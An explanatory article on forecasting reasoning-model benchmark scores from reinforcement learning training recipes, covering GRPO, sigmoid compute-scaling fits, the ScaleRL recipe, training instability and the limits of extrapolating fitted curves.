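# How predictable are capability gains from a fixed training recipe on reasoning benchmarks?

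## What it means to predict a benchmark score from a training recipe

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Since late 2024, the scores of such models on competition mathematics and programming tests have risen fast, and the question here is how much of that rise anyone could have forecast. A forecaster starts with a training recipe, which is the algorithm, data, settings and order of stages used to train a model. The amount of computing the developer uses is a separate quantity, not part of the recipe. The forecaster then tries to predict the finished model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of problems that every model can attempt.

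Whether this works depends a great deal on what is being forecast. A training run can follow its predicted curve while the best public score on a benchmark surprises most forecasters. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour) and found that the next 50,000 followed it closely. The record on FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, has been much less predictable. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points...*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier in early 2026, and its Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% by June. These results are compatible because the curve describes one model under one recipe, while the record belongs to whichever model is best at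 the time, with whatever changes of method went into it.

### How developers make a reasoning model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This stage has usually used the most compute. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, though they note that the compute used for reinforcement learning has since grown steeply. In most recipes, supervised fine-tuning comes after pretraining and teaches the model to imitate worked examples.

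The stage that matters most here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, so that correct attempts become more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open training recipe. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models had mostly relied on a reward model, a second network that estimates how good an answer is. *Tulu 3* replaced this with a simple checking function. Recipes differ in what surrounds this stage. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a fully open reasoning model, includes a round of preference tuning between the fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning. In preference tuning, the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

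In each training step described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model writes 16 separate attempts at each of 32 questions, 512 in all. A program then marks the attempts. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final answer, which the model must give in a set format, with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs the code against test cases. The program also rewards a correctly laid-out response, but it doesn't check whether the reasoning is sound.

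Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts at some problem are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each attempt an "advantage" that measures how far it beat its own group:

A = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

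The four correct attempts get an advantage of about +1.73 and the twelve wrong ones about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. Clipping limits how much any one update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. The process then repeats with the next 32 questions.

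If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, or all 16 succeed, the formula gives each attempt an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. It learns from problems it solves some of the time, so what a run can achieve depends on which problems the model could sometimes solve at the start and which others it begins to solve as it improves.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its pass rate (pass@1), the average share of problems it solves in a single attempt, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). When DeepSeek let the same trained model try each problem several times and took the most common answer, the score was 86.7%. A forecast therefore has to specify test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer, as well as the training recipe.

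### What stays fixed under a fixed recipe

A fixed recipe is one that the developer holds constant while increasing the compute and sometimes the size of the model. More compute usually means more training steps, which in the experiments of Khatri and colleagues meant further passes over the same problems. Their forecasting formula is stricter and applies only to a "fixed model and training data", so a larger model needs a separate curve. New training problems, a different algorithm, an extra training stage or a higher limit on answer length all count as changes of recipe.

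By this standard, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's recipe was not fixed even within its single training run. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both the model's performance and the length of its responses jumped. A curve fitted to the first 8,000 steps could not have predicted this, however good the fit, because the jump was caused by the developer's decision to change the limit.

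Released models depart further from a fixed recipe. DeepSeek-R1, the general-use model that followed R1-Zero, went through fine-tuning on a few thousand conversational examples, then reinforcement learning, then more fine-tuning, then a second reinforcement learning stage of 1,700 steps, with rewards for matching human preferences added only in the last 400. A later report from the company, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a pipeline that largely copies its predecessor's but replaces one reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation, in which a model produces its own answers and learns from how a teacher model would have continued them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude as the product of many rounds of training by 2026, and their developers have not published the full details. Fixed recipes are therefore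 mostly found in research experiments, and outsiders can rarely tell how closely a commercial model's training followed one.

A recipe also doesn't determine a score unless the starting model is specified. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions.

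### Three different forecasts

People who ask whether capability gains are predictable may mean any of three forecasts, and evidence about one is only weak evidence about the others.

The most modest forecast extends a run that has already started. The model, data and algorithm are fixed, and the forecaster uses the early part of the run to predict the rest. The 100,000 GPU-hour result is a forecast of this kind. It predicts performance on 1,000 held-out problems, which come from the same source as the training set but were kept out of training. Using it to predict a score on AIME or FrontierMath requires a further assumption about how well the gains carry over to other problems.

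Predicting how a recipe will scale up is harder. A developer has results from small runs and wants to know what a much larger budget or a larger model would deliver before paying for it. This is probably the forecast on which the most money depends. It is harder because there is no data from the large run to fit, and something that worked at small scale may become unstable or lose its advantage at large scale.

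A question about the best score any model will reach by a given date does not specify a training recipe. For example, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, drew 293 forecasters and resolved "No". Less than six months after the deadline, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main part of a corrected version of the benchmark (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). To predict the timing, a forecaster has to judge what several competing companies will invent, how much they will spend, how long their models may think during the test, and whether the test will change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model that has since taken the lead on FrontierMath's hardest tier, credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. A curve fitted to an earlier training run would contain no information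 about most of these factors.

### The benchmarks and where they stand

AIME is a three-hour American competition for strong high-school students. Each paper has 15 problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it. There are two papers a year, and UK AI Security Institute's *AIME 2026* uses their 30 problems as a test set. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points in a single pass through the set, so small differences between models mean little. The best result in Vals AI's *AIME*, a leaderboard from an independent testing company, was 98.13% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in April 2026. Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated, meaning they are too close to the maximum to tell models apart.

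FrontierMath consists of original problems written by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model may reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns the answer, often an integer or an algebraic expression. Answers are marked automatically. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, by Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, lists 338 problems, with 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in the harder Tier 4. OpenAI funded the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI gave 87% as the top score on Tiers 1–3 in June 2026. On Tier 4, OpenAI reports 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which matches solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

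The test has changed more than once. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, and scores rose across the board. The revision may explain some of the climb from under 10% to 88% on Tier 4, but it corrected only 12 of that tier's original 50 problems and removed 7, too few to explain most of the climb. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the group had also raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out. A chart that combines scores from before and after such changes mixes progress in the models with changes in how they were measured.

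SWE-bench Verified tests software engineering with 500 real issues from public GitHub repositories. The model has to find the relevant code and write a patch, and unit tests check whether the patch works. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 455 of the tasks as up to an hour's work and only 3 as more than four hours. The top score on 1 September 2026 was 97.0%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and Vals AI has retired this benchmark as well. Scores can also depend on the harness, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands. On Vals AI's leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of the tasks with one harness and 76.4% and 76.2% with two others.

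LiveCodeBench Pro takes its problems from the programming contest website Codeforces, the university competition ICPC and the school olympiad IOI. A continuous supply of new problems makes it less likely that a model was trained on them. Scores are Elo ratings, as in chess. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* explains that the model is rated as a virtual Codeforces contestant, on a scale where a novice has about 800 points and the best humans about 3,800. The highest rating in LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench Pro* is 2,887, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That list has only three models and its leader dates from early 2026, so the figure is better read as a minimum for late 2026. Elo ratings have no fixed maximum, so a forecast doesn't have to account for scores levelling off near 100%, but a curve with a ceiling has to be adapted before it can be fitted to them.

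### The standard set by pretraining

The idea of forecasting training results comes from pretraining, where it has worked well for years. Wolfe traces the history in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token of unseen text, falls along a power law as training compute grows, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same proportion. The pattern held over eight orders of magnitude. Compute here is roughly 6 × N × D floating-point operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The later Chinchilla study trained more than 400 models to work out how to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens, and concluded that the two should grow in proportion.

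Loss is not a capability, however, and the best-known attempt to cross that gap is OpenAI's, in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its researchers first predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own code, using the formula L(C) = aC^b + c and models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was highly accurate. They then turned to HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems, and fitted

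−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

to models with at most a thousandth of the compute, where α and k are positive constants. They registered the forecast before training finished, using only information from before it began. To make it, they set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published curve, for the third-easiest group, was very accurate, and the other groups came out almost as well, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

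This was a real forecast of a recipe at larger scale, and it is still impressive, but it applied only to problems that even the small models sometimes solved. Without those occasional successes there is no pass rate to extrapolate, so the method can't predict abilities that appear only at large scale. The same report includes a task on which larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

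Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested predictions across 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, so it did not hold a single recipe constant. The group held out the larger models' results and fitted an S-shaped curve to the rest. When extrapolating over a tenfold increase in compute, its predictions of overall benchmark scores were off by 6 percentage points on average. Individual tasks were much more erratic, and the method did poorly when only weak models were available to fit. In 2024, researchers still described predicting such capabilities as elusive in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

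Scaling laws are less developed for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Wolfe calls them "much messier and bespoke" than those of pretraining, and studies differ even in what they measure. Reinforcement learning forecasts also extrapolate less far. A forecast's extrapolation factor is the compute at which it is tested divided by the largest compute used to make it. This factor was at least 1,000 for GPT-4's coding score, but two for the 100,000 GPU-hour reinforcement learning run.

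## Forecasting one reinforcement learning run from its early part

The run behind that factor of two is the strongest public evidence that a reinforcement learning run can follow a forecast, though the forecast was of the most modest kind, extending a run already under way. Khatri and colleagues, based mainly at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for the study, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The longest run used about a quarter of those hours. Much of the rest went into finding a recipe that would stay predictable for so long, and that search affects how far the result generalises.

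### The curve and its four numbers

The method assumes that the pass rate on held-out problems traces a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, against the logarithm of compute:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the reinforcement learning compute used so far, in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the pass rate at that point. R0 is the pass rate before reinforcement learning starts, and A is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain (when C equals Cmid, the denominator is 2). B controls how steeply the curve climbs around that midpoint.

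B is easier to understand after some rearranging:

(R − R0) / (A − R) = (C/Cmid)^B

The left side is the gain made so far divided by the gain still to come. Every doubling of compute multiplies this ratio by 2^B.

In an invented run with R0 = 0.30, A = 0.60, B = 1 and Cmid = 4,000 GPU-hours, the model has made half of its possible gain of 0.30 by 4,000 hours, so its pass rate is 0.45. At 8,000 hours, compute is twice Cmid, so the model has made two thirds of the gain and the pass rate is 0.50. The pass rate is 0.54 at 16,000 hours and about 0.59 at 100,000. It rose five points in the doubling from 4,000 to 8,000 hours, four points in the next doubling, and less than five points over the last 84,000 hours.

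A forecaster doesn't know the ceiling A in advance and has to infer it from how the curve bends. Suppose the same run has pass rates of 0.40 at 2,000 hours, 0.45 at 4,000 and 0.50 at 8,000. These three points lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. But if the ceiling is 0.60, the ratio of gain made to gain remaining is 0.5, then 1, then 2, doubling each time as the formula requires. If the ceiling is 0.70, the ratios are 0.33, 0.6 and 1, which grow by a factor of 1.8 and then 1.67, so the formula doesn't quite fit.

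A curve with a ceiling of 0.70 and a slightly smaller B can pass through the first and third points and miss the middle one by less than half a percentage point, but at 100,000 hours it gives 0.65 instead of 0.59. Small measurement errors early in a run can therefore become large errors in the forecast, and much of the procedure exists to keep them small.

### From measurements to a forecast

Khatri and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on worked examples of reasoning. They trained it on Polaris-53K, an open collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems, after setting aside 1,000 of them at random. A typical run used 64 graphics processors to generate attempts at the problems and 16 to update the model.

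Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of the 1,000 held-out problems 16 times, and the pass rate at that step was the average over all 16,000 attempts. With this many attempts, random sampling adds a standard error of at most 0.4 percentage points. A single attempt at each of the 30 problems in a year's AIME papers would give a far noisier estimate.

They then discarded the data from roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, or about one pass through the training problems. The pass rate rose quickly and almost linearly during this period before it began to follow the curve. They chose this rule-of-thumb cut-off by trial, and it made little difference on their stable runs. For the longest run, fits starting at 0, 1,500 or 5,000 GPU-hours and ending at 50,000 all gave a ceiling of 0.645.

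To fit the curve, they tried 71 ceilings between 0.450 and 0.800, paired each with 100 values of Cmid, and calculated the best B for every pair. They chose the combination with the smallest squared error and extended the resulting curve to more compute. They then continued training and compared the new measurements with this forecast.

The choice of a sigmoid matters a good deal. Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, and Khatri and colleagues tried one on the longest run, which levelled off near 0.65. Fitted from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every held-out problem on every attempt. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the predicted ceiling to 0.74. The two formulas become almost identical at high compute, so a power law fitted to late data (30,000 to 60,000 hours, say) recovers the right ceiling,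 but a forecast that needs such a long run first is not much use.

### How the forecasts held up

The main test was the 100,000-hour run of the 8-billion-parameter model, which kept to the curve fitted to its first half. A second test used Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. The group fitted a curve to the first 16,000 hours and continued the run to 45,000, 2.8 times as long, and the later points again lay close to the curve. The group also trained the 8-billion-parameter model three times with the same recipe, fitting curves to the first 8,000 hours and continuing to 16,000. The three fitted ceilings varied by at most ±0.015, and the group adopted ±0.02 as its margin of error for a ceiling.

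These are good results, but the fitted parameters show how little of each run was left to predict. Putting them back into the formula gives the share of the total gain that each model had already made when the forecast began:

| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Tested at (GPU-hours) | Ceiling | Share of gain at end of fit | Share of gain at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, longest run | 50,000 | 100,000 | 0.645 | 93% | 98% |
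| Llama 4 Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 0.710 | 90% | 98% |
| 8 billion parameters, standard run | 8,000 | 16,000 | 0.610 | 90% | 97% |

The curve for the longest run allows a gain of at most about 3 percentage points between 50,000 and 100,000 hours, regardless of the starting pass rate. The limit is under 6 points for Scout and about 4 for the standard run. All three forecasts began after the steep part of the curve, so none tested whether the method can predict a large gain.

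They did test whether the method can detect that a run is levelling off and predict the score at which it will do so. This is harder than it sounds, since the power law fitted to the same data got that score badly wrong. It is also useful, because a developer 50,000 GPU-hours into the longest run could have learned from the curve that doubling the compute would add at most 3 points.

The method also worked when the group changed other settings. They tried longer answers, larger batches and different numbers of attempts per problem, each time fitting a curve to the first half of the planned compute and then completing the run. In each case the later measurements followed the forecast. The run with longer answers may have been the hardest test, since its gains came later. The group also trained one run on mathematics and code together and fitted a separate curve for each subject. The ceilings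 were similar, at 0.595 for mathematics and 0.615 for code, but B was 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for code, so the code score approached its ceiling much more gradually.

### What the recipe changes

Khatri and colleagues say their main goal was to find out which design choices still help at larger scale, rather than to forecast a fixed recipe. The curve let them compare recipes without training each one to the end. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), a newsletter commentary on the study, also presents it as mainly useful for such comparisons. Pretraining laws help a developer choose the configuration of a large run, whereas these curves mostly help decide which algorithm to keep running on a given starting model.

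A recipe can have a high ceiling or a fast approach to it, and the two need not go together. Compare the invented run from earlier with a second recipe that has the same starting pass rate and the same B, but a ceiling of 0.50 and a Cmid of 1,000 hours:

| GPU-hours | Ceiling 0.60, Cmid 4,000 | Ceiling 0.50, Cmid 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 5,000 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
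| 16,000 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 100,000 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

A researcher who compared the two recipes at 4,000 GPU-hours would pick the second, but the first is better for every budget above 5,000. Khatri and colleagues write in their conference slides that training for longer cannot fix a recipe with a low ceiling.

Allowing longer answers and using larger batches both slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Raising the limit on generated text from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 increased the time the model needed to make half of its gain from 2,500 GPU-hours to about 11,300, and lifted its ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645. Increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048 had almost the same effect on both numbers. The longest run used the larger batch, which is why its ceiling is above that of the standard run. Starting from the larger Scout model raised the ceiling further, to 0.710.

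The most surprising change was to numerical precision. The processors that generate attempts and the processors that update the model run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for each token. The training algorithm uses the ratio of these probabilities to set each token's weight, so small rounding errors distort the updates. Calculating the model's final layer in 32-bit precision on both sides raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A forecaster who knew only the algorithm and the data would have missed this increase.

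The loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, also changed the ceiling. GRPO, which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, clips its updates, so a token stops contributing once its probability has moved far enough in the rewarded direction. A later variant, DAPO, sets the upper and lower clipping limits separately. Khatri and colleagues found that DAPO's ceiling depended on the upper limit, rising and then falling as they loosened it. They obtained clearly higher ceilings with two alternatives, GSPO and CISPO. CISPO still learns from tokens that GRPO would clip but caps their weight, and its results barely changed when they varied the cap.

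Other choices mainly affected speed. One large gain came from PipelineRL, which reduces the time processors spend waiting. In the more common arrangement, the model generates a whole batch of attempts, and the trainer then makes several updates from it. Under PipelineRL, the processors generating answers receive each new version of the model immediately and use it to continue their unfinished answers. Different ways of normalising the advantages gave similar results.

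The study's abstract distinguishes effects on the ceiling from effects on speed more sharply than its detailed results support. The abstract says that the organisation of the work and the choice of training problems mostly affect efficiency. But an appendix describes PipelineRL, a way of organising the work, as one of the few choices that shift the ceiling, and the group reports a higher ceiling after permanently dropping problems that the model already solves at least 90% of the time. With a margin of ±0.02, small differences in the ceiling are hard to separate from differences in speed.

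### ScaleRL

Khatri and colleagues combined the best options, all of which already existed, into a recipe called ScaleRL. It uses PipelineRL, CISPO and 32-bit precision in the final layer, and it removes easy problems. It also ignores any problem on which all attempts succeed or all fail, since such problems give the model nothing to learn from. It interrupts long answers at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens by inserting a sentence telling the model that time is up and that it should give its final answer.

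On the held-out problems, ScaleRL had a higher fitted ceiling (0.61) than the group's versions of four published recipes: DeepSeek's, DAPO, Magistral and MiniMax-M1. The group rebuilt these four recipes on one starting model and one dataset, with some changes to suit its software, so the comparison doesn't show how the developers' own training would rank.

To see which components mattered, the group then reversed one ScaleRL choice at a time, training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours (about eight days on 80 GPUs). The ceiling stayed within the ±0.02 margin in every version, including the one without the precision fix and the one with DAPO's loss in place of CISPO. Efficiency did change, with B falling from 2.01 with CISPO to 1.77 with DAPO.

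The same precision fix added nine points in one recipe and roughly nothing in another, probably because the other components of ScaleRL already protect training from the errors that the fix removes. On the larger Scout model, removing the fix did hurt, even with everything else in place. A ceiling depends on the whole combination of model, data and recipe, so it is risky to forecast the effect of a new recipe by adding up the effects of its parts.

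### Recipes that break down

The sigmoid can only rise and flatten, so it can't represent a run that collapses, as several of the recipes in the study did when training went on long enough. The group's original baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and its version of DeepSeek's recipe after about 6,000.

Overlong answers were the usual sign of trouble. A model tends to write longer chains of reasoning as training proceeds, and the software cuts off any answer that exceeds the limit. Cut-off answers leave fewer useful attempts for each update. With a batch of 768, performance typically fell once 10–15% of answers were cut off, and it did not recover without intervention. ScaleRL kept the share of cut-off answers below 5% for more than 90% of training on the smaller model, and below 2% throughout on Scout.

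A curve fitted before such a collapse can match the data closely and still be useless for forecasting, because the pass rate may keep rising until the collapse begins. The share of cut-off answers is a better warning, and Khatri and colleagues advise developers to monitor it. Training with GSPO also sometimes diverged partway through a run, and the group looked for a bug but found none. Restarting from an earlier copy of the model worked for the smaller model but not for Scout.

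Instability also weakens some of the comparisons between recipes. The group first tested most design choices in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because some of the recipes could not survive much longer. Excluding the first 1,500 hours, a 4,000-hour run leaves fewer than twenty measurements for the fit. The ceiling of an unstable recipe is also somewhat hypothetical, since the recipe may break down before getting near it. The ±0.02 margin comes from ScaleRL runs that were four times as long, so the error on these early ceilings is probably larger. A gap of nine points between ceilings is still likely to be real, but a gap of two or three would be little evidence of a difference between recipes.

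The same problem arose in *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), which examines how to divide a compute budget among the number of problems in a batch, the attempts at each problem and the number of updates. Changing these carelessly made training unstable, and the resulting jumps in performance hid any underlying pattern. The researchers therefore had to establish what they call a "healthy" recipe before they could study scaling. They found that stability depended strongly on how hard the problems were for the starting model.

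Both studies first selected or repaired recipes for stability, then looked for predictable behaviour among them. Their results support forecasts for recipes with a record of long, stable runs. For an untried recipe, the larger uncertainty is whether training will remain stable enough to follow any curve.

### Held-out problems and public benchmarks

All the forecasts so far are of performance on held-out problems, mostly from Polaris-53K. Khatri and colleagues chose this measure following the practice in pretraining. Their curve predicts how well a model will do on more problems like those it is trained on.

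In runs with small batches, scores on public benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on held-out problems kept rising. Someone who predicted the held-out pass rate perfectly could still have expected benchmark gains that never came. Larger batches avoided this problem, and the run with a batch size of 2,048 scored much higher on benchmarks at every stage than the run with 768.

The group checked one popular explanation, that small-batch runs lose variety in their answers too quickly. Researchers measure this variety as entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy fell at nearly the same rate per step in both runs, so it doesn't explain the difference. Benchmark scores also tended to improve with fewer cut-off answers, longer answers and larger models. For the longest run, the score on the 2024 AIME papers rose steadily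 with compute. The group notes a general correlation between the two kinds of score but leaves a full explanation to later work.

Interconnects also criticizes the study for using a single mathematics dataset for most of its runs. The newsletter's author, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, reports that simple fine-tuning on reasoning traces is enough for 8-billion-parameter models to solve most problems of this type. Harder problems might produce differently shaped curves, and the author calls for other groups to repeat the work on different data. The study also leaves out tasks in which a model acts over many turns, as software agents do.

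### Repeat tests in 2026

Cheng and colleagues came closest to a replication, applying the same formula directly to public benchmarks. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics with some programming, and fitted the curve to the first 200 steps. They then continued both runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute. These runs are short compared with the 100,000-hour run, which took 7,400 steps, but the test is harder in one respect because the benchmark problems did not come from the training source.

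The forecasts worked well in mathematics but were much less reliable on coding and planning benchmarks. The average over five benchmarks was easier to predict than most of the individual benchmarks. Even in mathematics, the sigmoid was not always the best choice. The mathematics-only run stayed closer to a log-linear law, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, while the mixed run levelled off as the sigmoid predicts.

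Some of the fitted ceilings were plainly wrong as forecasts. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the mathematics-only run had gone from 29.4% to 35.3% by step 200, but the best-fitting curve had a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint more than a million GPU-hours away. For the mixed run, the ceiling on the same benchmark was 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. The model had already scored 36.7%, so changing the unit of compute changed the predicted further gain from almost 12 points to about 1.

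The invented example would lead us to expect a partial failure like this, because the curves for these runs had not flattened enough to reveal a ceiling and the measurements were noisier than an average over 16,000 attempts. Similarly, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports ceilings only for its smallest models, with 20 million parameters, because no others came close enough to levelling off. It estimates that each run of the larger models would need about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute.

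A more favourable result comes from theorem proving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They fitted the same sigmoid to long runs, some with millions of attempted proofs. Removing the last 30% of the main run lowered the fitted ceiling by only 1.6%, and dropping half of the points at random changed it by about 1.1%. They still treat the fitted ceiling as additional evidence, not as a substitute for training to the end.

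Their score is the share of 3,323 training problems that the model has solved at least once. It can never fall, even if the model gets worse, which makes it easier to fit than a pass rate. It is also a weaker test of ability than a score on held-out problems, because it only covers problems the model trained on.

Bailey and colleagues included CISPO among their baselines because it had a high ceiling in the Meta study, but it did worst of the three they tried. The model soon gave nearly the same answer on every attempt at a problem, so most problems had a success rate of either 0 or 1 and there was little left to learn from. They used CISPO without the rest of ScaleRL and began with a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning on Lean proofs, so this result does not contradict the earlier ranking. It does suggest that a developer should check a ranking of recipes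 before applying it to another model and task.

In the same experiments, the fitted curve was a reasonable forecast for ordinary reinforcement learning, but its ceiling did not limit a modified recipe. Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 of the problems unsolved after 4 million attempts. The group then added a second copy of the model to invent easier practice problems related to the unsolved ones, and a third copy to reject bad practice problems. This version passed the fitted ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds, and after 8 million attempts it had solved almost 10% of the problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved.

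Researchers have not settled on the sigmoid. Tan et al. (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe the gains of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters by a power law, the form that gave Khatri's group an impossible ceiling. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) does not fit a performance curve. It compares the scores that two saved copies of a model, from different points in training, give to every possible next token, and extends the change in a straight line to a later step. The extrapolated model got 44.6% on the 2024 AIME papers, compared with 41.9% for the model from real training, and it also scored higher on LiveCodeBench. The method can therefore improve a model with little compute, but it overestimated the gains from real training.

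## How far the fitted curves can be trusted beyond the data

The sigmoid's main rival is the log-linear law, which has no ceiling:

R(C) = R0 + b·log(C/Cref)

R(C) and R0 are the same as in the sigmoid. Cref is the compute at which the line passes through R0, and b is its slope. Each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. This can't continue forever, because the line would eventually pass 100%. But the law has only two numbers to fit, and over a short stretch of training it often matches the data as well as the sigmoid does. The two laws differ mainly in their forecasts for training beyond that stretch.

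### A straight line through the middle of an S-curve

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* derives the log-linear law from the sigmoid by replacing the curve with its tangent. The steps are short. Write x for the natural logarithm of C/Cmid, so that x is zero at the midpoint of the run. The share of the total gain made so far is then

1 / (1 + e^(−Bx))

Close to the midpoint, this is almost exactly 1/2 + Bx/4. Multiplying by the total gain, A − R0, and adding the starting pass rate gives

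R(C) ≈ (R0 + A)/2 + [B(A − R0)/4]·log(C/Cmid)

This is a straight line in the logarithm of compute, with slope b = B(A − R0)/4. It approximates the curve well over a wide range. In the invented run from earlier (R0 = 0.30, A = 0.60, B = 1, Cmid = 4,000 GPU-hours), the tangent stays within 0.8 percentage points of the curve from about 1,300 to 12,000 GPU-hours, a ninefold increase in compute.

If a forecaster has only the pass rates at 4,000 and 8,000 hours and draws a line through them, the line rises 5 points per doubling of hours and passes through R0 at 500 hours.

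| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 8,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16,000 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 32,000 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 64,000 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

The two laws differ by one point at 16,000 hours, a gap that would be hard to detect with most evaluations, and by almost seven points at 64,000. The line would reach 100% at about 8 million hours, long after the sigmoid had flattened just below 60%.

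### Why a short run cannot reveal its ceiling

The slope of the line depends on B(A − R0), so a low ceiling that the run approaches quickly can produce the same slope as a high ceiling that it approaches slowly. The bend in the curve distinguishes the two cases, but a short run may stop before reaching it.

A ceiling of 0.90 fits the points at 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 hours nearly as well as the ceiling of 0.70 in the earlier example. With B lowered to 0.66, the curve passes through the first and third points and misses the second by 0.6 percentage points. It predicts 0.70 at 64,000 hours, higher than even the straight line does. This is because the run has made only a third of its eventual gain by 8,000 hours and hasn't yet reached the steepest part of the curve.

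A miss of 0.6 points might just be detectable in an average over 16,000 attempts, but not in a typical AIME score. Cheng and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of a year's 30 AIME problems. With those 960 attempts, random sampling alone adds a standard error of up to 1.6 points.

Fits to the loss of small models have the same problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared independent fits, each based on 128 training runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data and extrapolated well over about a tenfold range. Further out, they gave very different values for the irreducible error, which is the floor that the loss approaches and corresponds to a ceiling on the pass rate. The paper concludes that such estimates are unreliable until the curve begins to level off.

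Better measurement doesn't make extrapolation fully reliable. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) simulated a small network's learning curve without noise, as if averaged over infinitely many runs. Even then, extrapolating accurately past a bend required data close enough to the bend.

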